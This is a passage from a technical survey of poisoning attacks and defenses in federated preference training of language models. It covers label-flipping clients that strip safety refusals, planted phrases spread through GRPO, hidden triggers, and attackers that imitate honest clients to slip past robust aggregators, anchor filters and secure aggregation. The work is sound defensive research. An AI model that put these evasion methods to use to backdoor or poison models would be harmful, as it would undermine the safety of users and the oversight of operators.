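Each client had 500 examples, and the server drew three of the ten clients in each of 100 rounds. The starting model was Llama2-7B without safety training. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that got a safe answer, according to an automated judge. It covers the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbors, as well as three rules designed to identify attackers. DnC removes updates that stand out along the main direction of variation, FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, and Residual gives less weight to those whose updates deviate from the general pattern.

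| Aggregation rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 66.2 | 43.3 | 66.2 | 43.3 |
| Averaging | 26.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Median | 23.9 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 10.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 14.0 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Krum | 27.9 | 9.4 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| DnC | 25.4 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| FoolsGold | 25.0 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 6.4 |
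| Residual | 23.7 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 |

The attack removed 60% to 87% of the safe answers under plain averaging. The best robust aggregator recovered about five percentage points, and which aggregator was best depended on the data. DnC did better in one case on a cruder measure, which looks for standard refusal phrases, raising the rate from 30.6% to 45.6%. This gain is well above the 4% maximum given in the paper's abstract, but the rate was 79.0% without an attack.

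The model's general helpfulness score hardly changed under plain averaging. With LMSYS-Chat, it fell from 4.19 to 4.14 or stayed at 4.19, and with WildChat, it fell from 4.75 to 4.54 or 4.40. As in the refusal experiments, a test of overall quality would have been a poor way to detect the poisoning.

Part of the failure comes from how the server drew its clients. If three of ten clients are malicious and the server picks three at random, there is an 18% chance that at least two of those picked are malicious. Attackers therefore outnumbered honest clients in about one round in five, so rules that rely on an honest majority could not rely on one in those rounds. Al Mamun and colleagues had two attackers among ten clients in every round, so honest clients were always in the majority. This may partly explain why they found that existing defenses stop such attacks, while Ye, Chai and colleagues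 found that these defenses do not. Al Mamun and colleagues' honest clients, unlike those in the other study, trained on refusals of harmful requests, which would have made a client teaching compliance stand out more.

Ye, Chai and colleagues offer another explanation, that honest and malicious clients learn nearly the same thing. Both train the model to answer in detail without refusing, and only the subject differs. To test this, they gave ten clients five different datasets, two of them harmful, and compared the directions of their updates after 100 rounds. The four malicious clients did not form a visible cluster, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

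Malicious and honest updates might resemble each other less in preference training. A pair with a flipped label pushes the model away from a refusal as well as toward a harmful answer, while honest clients with safety data push it in the opposite direction. But an honest client whose pairs reward detailed answers would still look somewhat like an attacker. No experiment has compared the two kinds of update under FedDPO.

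When 30% of clients were malicious, the attack was no weaker with 100 clients than with 50. Safe answers fell from 56.0% to 11.4% with 50 clients and from 54.6% to 9.4% with 100. This is expected with averaging, because the attackers' influence depends on their share of the clients, not their number. With the Krum and DnC defenses, the rate of safe answers was between 11% and 15%. Ye, Chai and colleagues did not test small malicious fractions, such as 1%.

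*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reported similar results for a newer model, Llama3.1-8B, in much the same arrangement, also with 30% malicious clients. Multi-Krum raised the share of safe answers from 14.8% to 20.6% when honest clients had LMSYS-Chat data, but lowered it from 7.9% to 4.4% when they had WildChat data. The trimmed mean lowered the share in both cases.

Ye, Chai and colleagues had more success repairing the model after training. The server trained the final poisoned model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, some of them refusals of harmful requests. Examples written by another language model raised the share of safe answers from 26.0% to 84.2% in the first setting of the table, above the unattacked model's 66.2%. Examples written by the poisoned model itself raised it to 72.9%, although helpfulness fell from 4.14 to 3.73. Examples from an existing dataset raised it to only 44.2%.

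The server's operator could do this because they knew which behavior to repair. They would not know to train the model to answer questions about lawyers or the Democratic Party if poisoning had taught it to refuse them. In a pooled, non-federated setting, Al Mamun and colleagues tried further training on unrelated material, using 1,000 instructions about cricket. After 150 passes over the data, the model still refused 26% of questions about the Democratic Party.

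### Varying the number of attackers and the aggregator together

None of the alignment experiments gives results for several aggregators at several fractions of malicious clients. *FedLNS* (2026) does, but for a GPT model learning to predict Wikipedia text. It measures perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing between, so lower is better. The table shows how much perplexity rose when the malicious fraction went from zero to 40%.

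| Aggregation rule | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% |
| Averaging with a limit on update size | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | 36% |
| Median | 18% |
| Multi-Krum | 17% |
| FLAME | 15% |
| FedLNS | 3% |

Two of the standard defenses did worse than no defense. The defenses also ranked differently than they did for unsafe answers, where the median and Multi-Krum had no consistent advantage over averaging. That may be because the attack in *FedLNS* damages the model's predictions in general, whereas a client that trains on fluent harmful answers leaves most predictions intact. Even without attackers, the model trained with FedLNS had a perplexity of about 1,250, which means it had learned very little, so these results are a poor guide to how a well-trained chat model would respond.

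### Clients that poison their own rewards

In FedRLHF, each client defines its own reward and trains the policy against it. *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024) reports the closest test of an attack on such a system. Clients learned simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk, and the server averaged their policies over 200 rounds. One malicious client changed the rewards it received but otherwise trained normally.

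The attacker replaces its sequence of rewards R with

R̂ = R − ε · g/‖g‖,

where g is the direction in which a change in rewards would most improve the training objective. The attacker moves the rewards the opposite way, and ε, the budget, is the total size of the change. To find g it has to know which actions are really good. In the version for actor-critic methods such as PPO, it therefore keeps a private critic, a network that estimates future reward, trained on the true rewards. It uploads a second critic trained on the poisoned ones. The private critic carries over from round to round, while the public one starts afresh from the server's average.

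The number of honest clients that one attacker could overcome depended heavily on the attack budget, ε. At ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single action in the simplest tasks, one attacker succeeded against systems of up to three or four clients in total, a malicious fraction of 25% to 33%. At ε = 100, a single attacker damaged a system of 100 clients. The choice of changes to the rewards also mattered, because random changes had little effect under PPO.

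The accompanying proof supports the same conclusion. It covers plain averaging after a single local step and guarantees a loss of performance only if the budget is small enough. The maximum budget decreases with the number of clients and increases with the learning rate.

If these results carried over to FedRLHF, Fan and colleagues' assumed limit on the size of feedback would matter at least as much as the number of attackers. However, a client that controls its own software could ignore that limit.

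A defense that gives less weight to unreliable clients protected three of the simpler control tasks but failed on a harder one, which involved a running robot with many joints. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that aggregation rules from ordinary federated learning perform poorly in federated reinforcement learning and remain vulnerable to known attacks. None of this work involved language models or human preferences, and a person's opinion of an answer is far more ambiguous than a walking robot's reward.

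### Participants that share poisoned answers

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes attacks on language models trained with GRPO across several computers. The participants exchange answers instead of model updates, and each trains its own copy of the model on everybody's answers. A fixed rule gives an answer a reward of 1 if its format and final result are correct and 0 otherwise. This experiment is the least similar to federated preference alignment because there are no preference labels to flip, but it exposes a weakness that preference training may share.

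GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. An answer with reward r gets the advantage (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for those answers. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution begins with "All hail to the thief," training reinforces that phrase along with the mathematics.

In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The honest participants' models soon copied what the attacker had added.

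- They inserted the planted phrase in almost 100% of answers within 40 training steps.
- They wrote that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 makes 5 in about 90% of cases.
- They imported a software library of the attacker's choice in just over half of their programs.
- They wrote answers more than twice as long as normal when the attacker submitted the longest correct answers it could generate.

Blagoev and colleagues use a short calculation to explain why poisoning a minority of the answers is enough. Suppose a share p of the answers to a prompt are poisoned and correct, and all the others are wrong. Each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and their combined pull on the model is p times that, or √(p(1 − p)). The pull is greatest at p = 0.5, so an attacker who supplies all the answers to a prompt does best by poisoning half of them and filling the rest with nonsense. At p = 0.2, the pull is still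 80% of the maximum.

The calculation also shows that the attack fails when the honest answers are correct too, because all the rewards are then equal and the poisoned answers have no advantage. Attacks worked best early in training, before the honest models had learned the task. Models with 3 billion parameters usually took longer to poison than smaller ones.

When all participants answered the same prompts, the attack failed if only a very small fraction of them were malicious, because the attacker's answers had to compete with honest ones. The false equation spread almost as well at lower malicious fractions when each participant answered its own prompts. Federated preference training is more like this second arrangement, since each client chooses its own prompts and other clients' data don't directly contradict its own.

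Blagoev and colleagues also tested the usual KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, with β set to 0.01 and 0.1. The penalty gave little protection and slowed honest clients' learning.

A preference attacker could exploit the same weakness using only correctly labeled pairs, in which the preferred answer really is better but also contains a brand name or a false aside. Baumgärtner and colleagues did something similar with pooled data by rewriting good answers to mention a target. The experiments with GRPO suggest that such additions can spread quickly, but in DPO the rejected answer also matters. Nobody has tested the attack with federated preferences.

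Two defenses partly worked. In the first, each participant checks whether its own model could plausibly have produced every token of an incoming answer. This stopped the planted phrase and the malicious library but not the false equation, because "5" is a plausible token after "2 + 2 =". The second defense uses a separate language model as a judge. It stopped the same two attacks, and the honest models also unlearned the false equation after about 50 steps. However, the judge rejected a quarter of the correct, honest solutions in a separate test. Neither defense stopped the overlong answers, which contain nothing wrong. Both defenses require reading the answers, which a FedDPO server cannot do.

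## Can the server tell an attacker from a client with unusual preferences?

The server cannot distinguish an attacker from a client with unusual preferences by their updates alone. An attacker who trains on a minority's preferences sends what a sincere member of that minority would send. Unless the server has other information, its operator can block the attacker only by deciding that some preferences don't count, whoever holds them. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who injects misinformation, and write that "no existing method handles this."

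### Two worlds with the same updates

The earlier example of a rare topic shows why. Suppose only 9 of 100 equal clients have data on whether to follow a hospital's advice. Four of them prefer answer A, which recommends following the advice, in 80% of their comparisons. The other five prefer answer B, which recommends ignoring it, in 80% of theirs.

If the five clients are sincere, their votes should count, and A's share is 46.7%. If an attacker runs all five and invented their comparisons, only the votes of the four honest clients should count, and A's share is 80%.

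If the attacker writes the comparisons that the community would have written and then trains as instructed, the server receives identical uploads in both worlds. Any rule that uses only the uploads must therefore produce the same reward margin in both. The correct margins are −0.13 and 1.39, so the rule's margin is off by at least 0.76 in one of the worlds. Further rounds add no evidence because those uploads are identical too. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) formalizes this argument as a lower bound on error, and *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extends that bound.

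The argument does not cover a Byzantine client whose upload no preference data could produce. A server can reject such uploads, so attackers have to send something an honest client could have sent. The server can also spot an attacker if one model can satisfy every honest client. Honest gradients then all approach zero as training finishes, and an attacker whose gradients do not shrink stands out. One model could satisfy every honest client if they ask about different subjects but would agree on the answers. It cannot do so in the hospital example, because one model cannot prefer both A and B for the same prompt.

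An attacker can also make a real view look more common than it is. The same paper describes a "mimic" attack, in which malicious clients copy the upload of one honest client. In a test on handwritten digits where 5 of 25 clients were malicious and the honest clients' data differed, accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. Verifying who the clients are would help more against this attack than inspecting their uploads.

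Rules that discount unusual clients can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. In a test with no malicious clients and some digits much rarer than others, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned mainly the most common digits.

Knowing a client's intentions would not always tell the operator whether to exclude that client. A hospital network might not want its assistant to discourage vaccination, even if the clients who prefer such answers are sincere. The operator would then have to justify excluding them on medical grounds.

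### Trusted anchor clients

Jiang and colleagues suggest adding a small set of trusted "anchor" clients to a robust aggregator. The anchors' gradients define a safe region, and the server discards updates that differ too much from them in direction or length. It compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for updates at right angles. Jiang and colleagues present this as a heuristic that makes attacks harder, but their experiments included no attackers.

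An invented example with three subjects shows how such a filter can go wrong.

| Client | General helpfulness | Vaccines | Law | Length | Cosine with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor hospital | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Attacker | 10 | −3 | 0 | 10.4 | 0.92 |
| Honest legal clinic | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10.2 | 0.20 |

A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the legal clinic because it works on a different subject. The threshold would keep the attacker because most of its training is ordinary, even though its update cancels those of three anchors on vaccines. A limit on length would not separate the attacker from the clinic either.

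Attackers can also deliberately keep their updates in the safe region. *EnCAgg* (2026), a clustering defense paper, lists one published attack that keeps malicious updates within the range of honest updates in distance, direction and length, and another that aligns them with the directions of honest updates. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested a related attack on image and sentiment classifiers. The attackers trained a model with a hidden trigger in advance, then steered the shared model toward it, using their own clean data to estimate what honest updates look like. Malicious and honest updates did not differ significantly in statistical tests, and a standard outlier rule had a 3.5% chance of catching a malicious one.

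Lai and colleagues also derived how many attackers this takes, and the number falls as honest clients become more diverse. With the settings of their main experiments and no variation in the angles, their formula gives the share of attackers needed as about 32% of clients if honest updates lie at 60 degrees to the attackers' and 2.6% at 80 degrees. The measured effect of diversity was much smaller, with the attack succeeding 83% of the time on the most diverse data and 80% on the most uniform.

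Anchors from the community that distrusts hospitals would keep the server from excluding that community, but they would also widen the safe region to include anyone who imitates it. If the operator leaves them out, its choice of anchors determines whose views count, which is close to the problem with central annotation that Jiang and colleagues want to solve.

### Prompts with known safe answers

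Another of their heuristics checks each client's preferences on safe prompts against known safe behavior. Under FedDPO, the server could load a client's adapter and test whether the model still prefers to refuse the bomb question. Under FedBis, it could have the client's selector choose between a refusal and a recipe. This would test behavior, which a comparison of weights does not show. It would probably catch a client that teaches general compliance, but it would miss a hidden trigger or a refusal on one topic unless the test prompts included them.

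A strict check could also exclude honest clients if training on ordinary instructions weakens refusals, as may have happened in the FedDetox experiment.

On contested prompts, the "known" answer depends on whose votes the operator counted. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two RLHF datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that annotators may disagree because a prompt is ambiguous or because their values differ, so disagreement is not always error.

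An operator could limit the test to prompts on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the bomb question. That would be fairer to minorities but would not help with the hospital example.

### A limit on distance from a shared prior

As a longer-term direction, Jiang and colleagues propose treating a client as honest only if its preferences lie within a fixed distance of a shared prior. They suggest the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For a single choice between A and B, the distance is the difference in the percentage of votes for A.

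The table applies the idea to the hospital example, with a prior of 80% for A. The last two columns assume that all five disputed clients are attackers who go as far as the limit allows. The final column also assumes that the other 95 clients all have data on the topic.

| Limit | Lowest share for A that a client may have | Sincere community | A's overall share, rare topic | A's overall share, common topic |
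|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 50% | Excluded | 63% | 78.5% |
| 60 points | 20% | Included | 47% | 77% |
| None | 0% | Included | 36% | 76% |

This is the most promising of the three proposals because a tight limit reduces the damage without requiring the server to identify the attackers. But it makes little difference on a common topic, and on the rare topic it keeps A ahead only by excluding the community.

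The server would also have to infer these distances from updates or trust the clients' reports, and the result would depend on how the operator measures distance between texts. A legal clinic's texts in Bangladesh might be far from an English-language prior because of their language and subjects, even if the clinic agrees with everyone else about which answers are good.

### What an attacker can reach in a personalized model

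The conflict in the hospital example arises because one model has to serve everyone. A personalized system can answer members of the community differently from other users, so there is less need to exclude them. Two designs from 2026 personalize preference alignment in this way, but neither paper includes tests against attackers. The conclusions about poisoning below are therefore inferences, drawn partly from attacks on image classifiers.

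*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides each client's language model into shared and private parts. The server averages the LoRA adapters, weighted by dataset size. Each client keeps its own output layer, a reward head that scores answers, and a small bottleneck layer that feeds both. In each round, the client trains the private parts with the adapter frozen, then the adapter with the private parts frozen.

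On film review data split among ten clients, the resulting models ranked 85.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 76.5% for FedDPO. With three clients from different fields, they averaged 73.4%, compared with 68.3% for FedDPO. Both experiments used DistilGPT2, a small model.

A malicious client can still poison the adapter, which processes every client's prompts before they reach the private layers. *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of attack on image classifiers with a shared encoder and private output layers. When attackers did nothing more than supply poisoned data, the trigger worked on 14% of handwritten-digit images. Each client's private layers had adapted to different data, so a trigger that fooled the attacker's layers often failed on other clients' layers.

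BapFL avoids this by training the attacker's private layer only on clean images and using the poisoned ones to change only the encoder. It also adds noise to the private layer to imitate other clients' private layers. This raised the success rate to 94%, and further training on honest clients' clean data did not lower it. Attackers made up a large share of each round, two of five clients, but the success rate was still 90% with only one attacker.

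FedPDPO's alternating schedule would make a similar attack easy. A client that controls its software could use honest pairs while training the parts of the model it keeps private and poisoned pairs while training the adapter. Honest clients' output layers would also be easier to imitate than image classifiers trained from scratch, because they presumably all start from the same pretrained layer.

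The protection a client gets from keeping part of its model private depends on which part it is. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) attacked image classifiers in which only the normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, stayed private. With 10% malicious clients, its new trigger worked on 97% of images in one dataset and an old, simple trigger worked on 95%, so keeping these layers private evidently offered little protection. FedPDPO keeps more of the model private, but a client can correct only what its own data cover. A hospital with many comparisons about medical advice might undo a poisoned adapter's effect on that subject, but a legal clinic with none probably would not.

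### Do separate groups contain the damage?

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FedVPA-GP. As in FedBis, clients train a selector that chooses between answers, but this selector also takes a list of 32 numbers describing the client's tastes. Each client estimates these numbers from its preferences and uploads their means and variances along with its selector weights. The server sorts the means into two groups of equal size, and later training pulls each client's numbers toward a prototype for its group. Finally, the server uses the selector to train a language model that takes the taste numbers as input.

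In the main tests, half the clients had only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half had only comparisons about harmlessness. With ten clients and Gemma-2B, FedVPA-GP had win rates of 73.2% on helpfulness and 96.3% on harmlessness, compared with 52.3% and 83.1% for FedDPO.

The groups would not isolate a poisoned selector, because the server averages selector weights over all participating clients regardless of group. Because the groups must be equal in size, if two of ten clients are attackers with similar invented tastes, the server has to put three honest clients in their group, and training then pulls those clients toward the attackers' prototype. Unequal groups caused little trouble in the experiments, but the minority clients there were honest. With an 80/20 split, FedVPA-GP still beat FedBiscuit by 17 points on both measures. Attackers could similarly manipulate FedBiscuit's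 clusters through the losses they report.

If grouping did separate attackers from other clients, the attackers could gain a part of the model that serves their preferences, and anyone with similar taste numbers could receive its answers. The server might also mistake attackers who reward compliance with harmful requests for clients who value helpfulness, and group them together. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, honest clients whose data most resembled the attackers' were the most vulnerable to the trigger. Grouping may therefore protect the majority while concentrating the harm on the minority that the attackers imitate.

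### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

All the checks proposed by Jiang and colleagues require information about individual clients, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. In a common version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its upload and the other subtracts. Each upload looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the uploads together.

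This makes many more situations look the same to the server. In the earlier ten-client example, eight honest clients reached a margin of 1.386 and two attackers reached −1.386. Their uploads add up to about 8.3, the same total as if ten honest clients had each uploaded 0.832. The server can still test the combined model on safe prompts and discard a bad round, but it cannot tell which clients to exclude from the next one.

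*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) describes a compromise in which clients split their updates into coded shares and exchange them, so the server can reconstruct the distances between updates without seeing any individual update. The server uses these distances to find each update's nearest neighbors, combines those neighbors, and applies a robust aggregator to the results.

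The protocol needs more than max(3b, 2(z + b)) clients, where b is the number of Byzantine clients and z the number who may collude to spy on others. If z is 1, it can tolerate three Byzantine clients out of ten. Each client's traffic grows roughly with the square of the number of clients, so going from 10 to 100 clients multiplies it by about 100. Egger and Bitar reduce this traffic by sending compact estimates of gradients. Their server can detect that an update is far from the others, but it cannot run the safe-prompt check on a single client.

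FedVPA-GP conflicts with secure aggregation more directly, because the server has to see each client's taste numbers to form the groups. The server also sends these numbers to the clients in the next round, so a malicious client receives a summary of the tastes it might want to imitate.

*SRFed* (2026) filters encrypted updates by grouping similar ones, so the server can compare clients without reading their updates. Its proof of robustness assumes that most clients are honest and that malicious updates diverge from honest ones. An attacker who imitates the community in the hospital example violates the second assumption, whether or not the updates are encrypted.

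## Do robust aggregation rules protect against flipped labels?

Robust aggregators protect well against flipped labels when honest clients send similar updates. When honest clients differ strongly, a plain average can do better, because a rule that limits outliers also limits honest clients with unusual data. The evidence for both findings comes from theory and image classifiers. Nobody appears to have tested a robust aggregator against malicious clients in federated preference training.

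### How the rules treat an outlier

Of the four rules that come up most often, Krum and the trimmed mean need f̂, the server's guess at how many of the n clients are malicious.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum keeps one client's whole upload. It finds the n − f̂ uploads nearest to each upload (counting the upload itself), adds up their distances, and keeps the upload with the smallest total.
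- Centered clipping starts from a guess, such as the previous round's result. It shortens every upload's difference from that guess to at most a threshold τ, then adds the average difference to the guess.

Suppose six clients each upload a change to a single reward weight, and one of them is malicious. Where the honest clients in the table are similar, they upload 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. In the last column, one honest client has all the honest data on the subject and uploads 5, while the other four upload 0. The honest average is 1 in every column. The server sets f̂ to 1 and clips at τ = 0.5, starting from 0.8.

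| Rule | Similar honest clients, attacker uploads −1 | Similar honest clients, attacker uploads −100 | One honest client has all the data, attacker uploads −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.67 | −15.83 | 0.67 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Centered clipping | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

As intended, the robust rules give the same result whether the attacker uploads −1 or −100. In the last column, however, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all ignore the only honest client that has any information about the subject.

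### When the plain average has the smaller error

The average is off by δA, where A is the attacker's distance from the honest average. This error is 2/6, or 0.33, whenever the attacker uploads −1. The trimmed mean is off by ξ/4, where ξ is the distance of the farthest honest upload from the honest average. Its error is 0.05 for the similar clients (ξ = 0.2) and 1 when one client has all the data (ξ = 4).

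Peng and colleagues prove a general version. They call an aggregator ρ-robust if its output never lies farther than ρξ from the honest average, whatever the malicious clients send. No rule can achieve a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) while δ is at most a third, and with one attacker in six this minimum is 0.25. They then consider clients that flip labels but otherwise train as instructed, and show that training ends with a lasting error of order

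- ρ²ξ² with a ρ-robust aggregator,
- δ²A² with the plain mean.

The error is the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss, averaged over the run. Both results have the same hidden constants, so the mean has the better guarantee whenever δA is smaller than ρξ.

Peng and colleagues prove that any rule that does not know which clients are honest has a worst-case error at least of order δ² min{A², ξ²}. The proof uses the same kind of argument as the hospital example, where two different worlds produce identical uploads. If A is no larger than ξ, the mean already matches this limit, so no other rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. If A is much larger than ξ, the limit leaves room for robust rules to do better than the mean.

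The table shows the factor that multiplies ξ² when A and ξ are of the same order. FABA repeatedly discards the upload farthest from the average of those remaining.

| Rule | Order of the error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ² | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.111 | 0.563 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 0.250 | 9.000 |
| Centered clipping | δ | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

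These figures show only orders of magnitude because they leave out constants that differ between the rules. The proof for the trimmed mean includes an extra factor of 9 times the number of honest clients or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller. With nine honest clients and δ = 0.1, this raises the proven limit from 0.016 to 1.27. Including the constants for the other rules gives limits of 0.08 for FABA and 2.4 for centered clipping. All of these are upper limits, and the actual error can be far lower.

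The comparison also depends on A and ξ being similar. Peng and colleagues prove this for softmax regression in an extreme case, where each honest client holds examples of a single class that no other honest client has. Even then, with ten classes, nine honest clients and features of similar size, their bounds allow A to be almost eight times ξ, which would multiply the mean's error by about 60. In their experiments, the two distances were close.

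### Flipped labels in image classification

Those experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious, and two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The malicious client changed each label b to 9 − b, or to whichever label the current model gave the lowest probability. When the server spread the data evenly across clients, nearly every rule came close to the accuracy reached without an attack, though in softmax regression the mean did noticeably worse than the others. When each client held a single class, every rule lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least. The results were generally similar with two or three malicious clients.

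A further test varied how unevenly the digits were spread across clients. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network when the malicious client flipped all its labels. A lower concentration means clients' data differ more. LFighter, a defense against label flipping, groups the gradients into two clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

| Concentration | Mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
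|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 1 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.05 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 81.1 |
| 0.03 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The mean was best only in the most uneven setting, where it beat centered clipping by just over two points. At concentrations of 0.1 and 0.03, it was 11 points behind LFighter. An operator who chose the mean because of the theorem would have risked much more than they stood to gain, at least against a client that flips all its labels. The mean did better against weaker attacks. When the malicious client flipped 40% of its labels, the mean was already ahead at a concentration of 0.1, with 94.2% to 92.7% for centered clipping, the next best.

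The case for the mean is stronger when nobody attacks. At a concentration of 0.01 and with no flipped labels, the mean reached 94.6% and the trimmed mean 80.1%, a gap of 14.5 points, which is larger than the drop the attack caused in the mean's result.

A follow-up, *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), studies networks without a server, where clients exchange models only with their neighbors. It shows that the error of a robust rule then depends on the largest share of malicious neighbors that any honest client has, while the error of a weighted mean still depends on the share of malicious clients in the whole network. In one test network, a tenth of all clients were malicious, but some honest clients had neighborhoods that were a third malicious. If A and ξ are similar, squaring these shares favors the mean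 by a factor of 11. Tests with MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, fit this pattern. Robust rules such as FABA did better when clients' data were similar or differed mildly, while the weighted mean was best or among the best when the data differed strongly.

### Do flipped preferences meet the same conditions?

For a linear reward model, they do. A pair's gradient is never longer than its feature difference, with or without a flip, and flipping all of a client's labels adds the client's average feature difference, z̄, to its gradient. If the client would otherwise have been within ξ of the honest average, it follows that

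A ≤ ξ + ‖z̄‖.

For DPO with a log-linear policy, β multiplies the second term. When ‖z̄‖ is no larger than ξ, A is at most 2ξ, and flipped labels meet the condition under which the mean is close to the best possible rule. This means the flipped preferences must look hardly more unusual than those of the most unusual honest client. An attacker who imitates a sincere minority meets this condition by design. No other rule could then do much better than the mean, but the damage may still be serious.

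If honest clients agree, ξ is close to zero while ‖z̄‖ is not, and robust rules have a clear advantage. In the earlier ten-client example, the median reward margin is the honest clients' 1.386 whether the two attackers flip their labels or fabricate unanimous votes, so neither attack has an effect.

In the rare-topic example, by contrast, the median change is zero because 91 of the 100 clients upload no change to the topic's features. A trimmed mean that drops five values from each end also gives zero, because it removes all four honest clients with data on the topic along with the five attackers. The shared margin stays at 0, slightly better than the −0.13 implied by the votes of those nine clients. But even without attackers, the median would leave the margin at 0, whereas averaging would reach the correct value of 1.386. If the reference policy already favors the wrong answer, for example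 by complying with a harmful request, the median leaves that behavior in place. Real language models share features between topics, so under the median they would probably still learn part of the correct preference.

The condition is harder to establish for an actual language model, because a neural network's gradients have no limit that holds for all parameter values. Long fabricated answers could make the gradients even larger, but the theorem covers only label poisoning. Peng and colleagues measured A and ξ only in image classifiers. Measuring them under FedDPO would require no new method, since an experimenter who simulates all the clients can compute every gradient.

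LoRA adapters add another difficulty because Krum and the median compare the matrices B and A, while the model's behavior depends on their product BA. Multiplying B by 2 and dividing A by 2 changes the upload but not the model, so two clients that have learned the same correction can upload different matrices.

### Local training and small rounds

In the algorithm that Peng and colleagues analyze, each client sends one gradient-based update per step, computed from the same shared model, but FedDPO clients take many steps before they upload. If no single gradient is longer than G, then E steps of size η move a client's model by at most ηEG, so a client that follows the schedule still cannot upload an arbitrarily large change. But the assumption that A and ξ stay similar can fail. Longer local training can increase A without increasing ξ, which favors a robust rule, because the model of a client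 with unanimous fabricated votes keeps moving after honest clients' models have settled.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes robust aggregation after several local steps, but for Byzantine clients. Neither paper covers the combination FedDPO would need, which is the plain mean with flipped labels and several local steps.

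The number of clients per round matters just as much. Ye and colleagues drew two clients per round, as did the FedDetox experiment. With two uploads, the median equals the mean, trimming one value from each end leaves nothing to average, and Krum cannot rank the uploads because they are equally far from each other. Robust aggregation would have done nothing in either experiment. With three clients per round, it can tolerate at most one attacker.

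Even with larger rounds, it is hard to choose f̂, the assumed number of Byzantine clients. Chen and colleagues prove that a robust aggregator can fail arbitrarily badly if f̂ is lower than the true number f. The trimmed mean can fail this way because an extreme value that survives trimming enters the average. Setting f̂ too high weakens the best possible guarantee, which is proportional to f̂/(n − f − f̂). With ten clients, one of them Byzantine, this ratio worsens from 0.125 at f̂ = 1 to 0.8 at f̂ = 4. The right value also changes from round to round when clients are sampled. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round, a round contains one attacker on average, but 26% of rounds contain two or more. With flipped labels, guessing too low does less harm because whatever survives trimming is still a limited distance from the honest average.

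Chen and colleagues also list guarantees for individual rules. With ten clients, one of them Byzantine, the trimmed mean's squared error is at most 0.84 times the average squared distance of honest uploads from their mean. The bound is 5.1 times that distance for the median and 6.75 times for Krum, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.125 times. Krum's guarantee is weak even with few attackers because it outputs a single client's upload, however many honest clients there are.

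### Clients that can send anything

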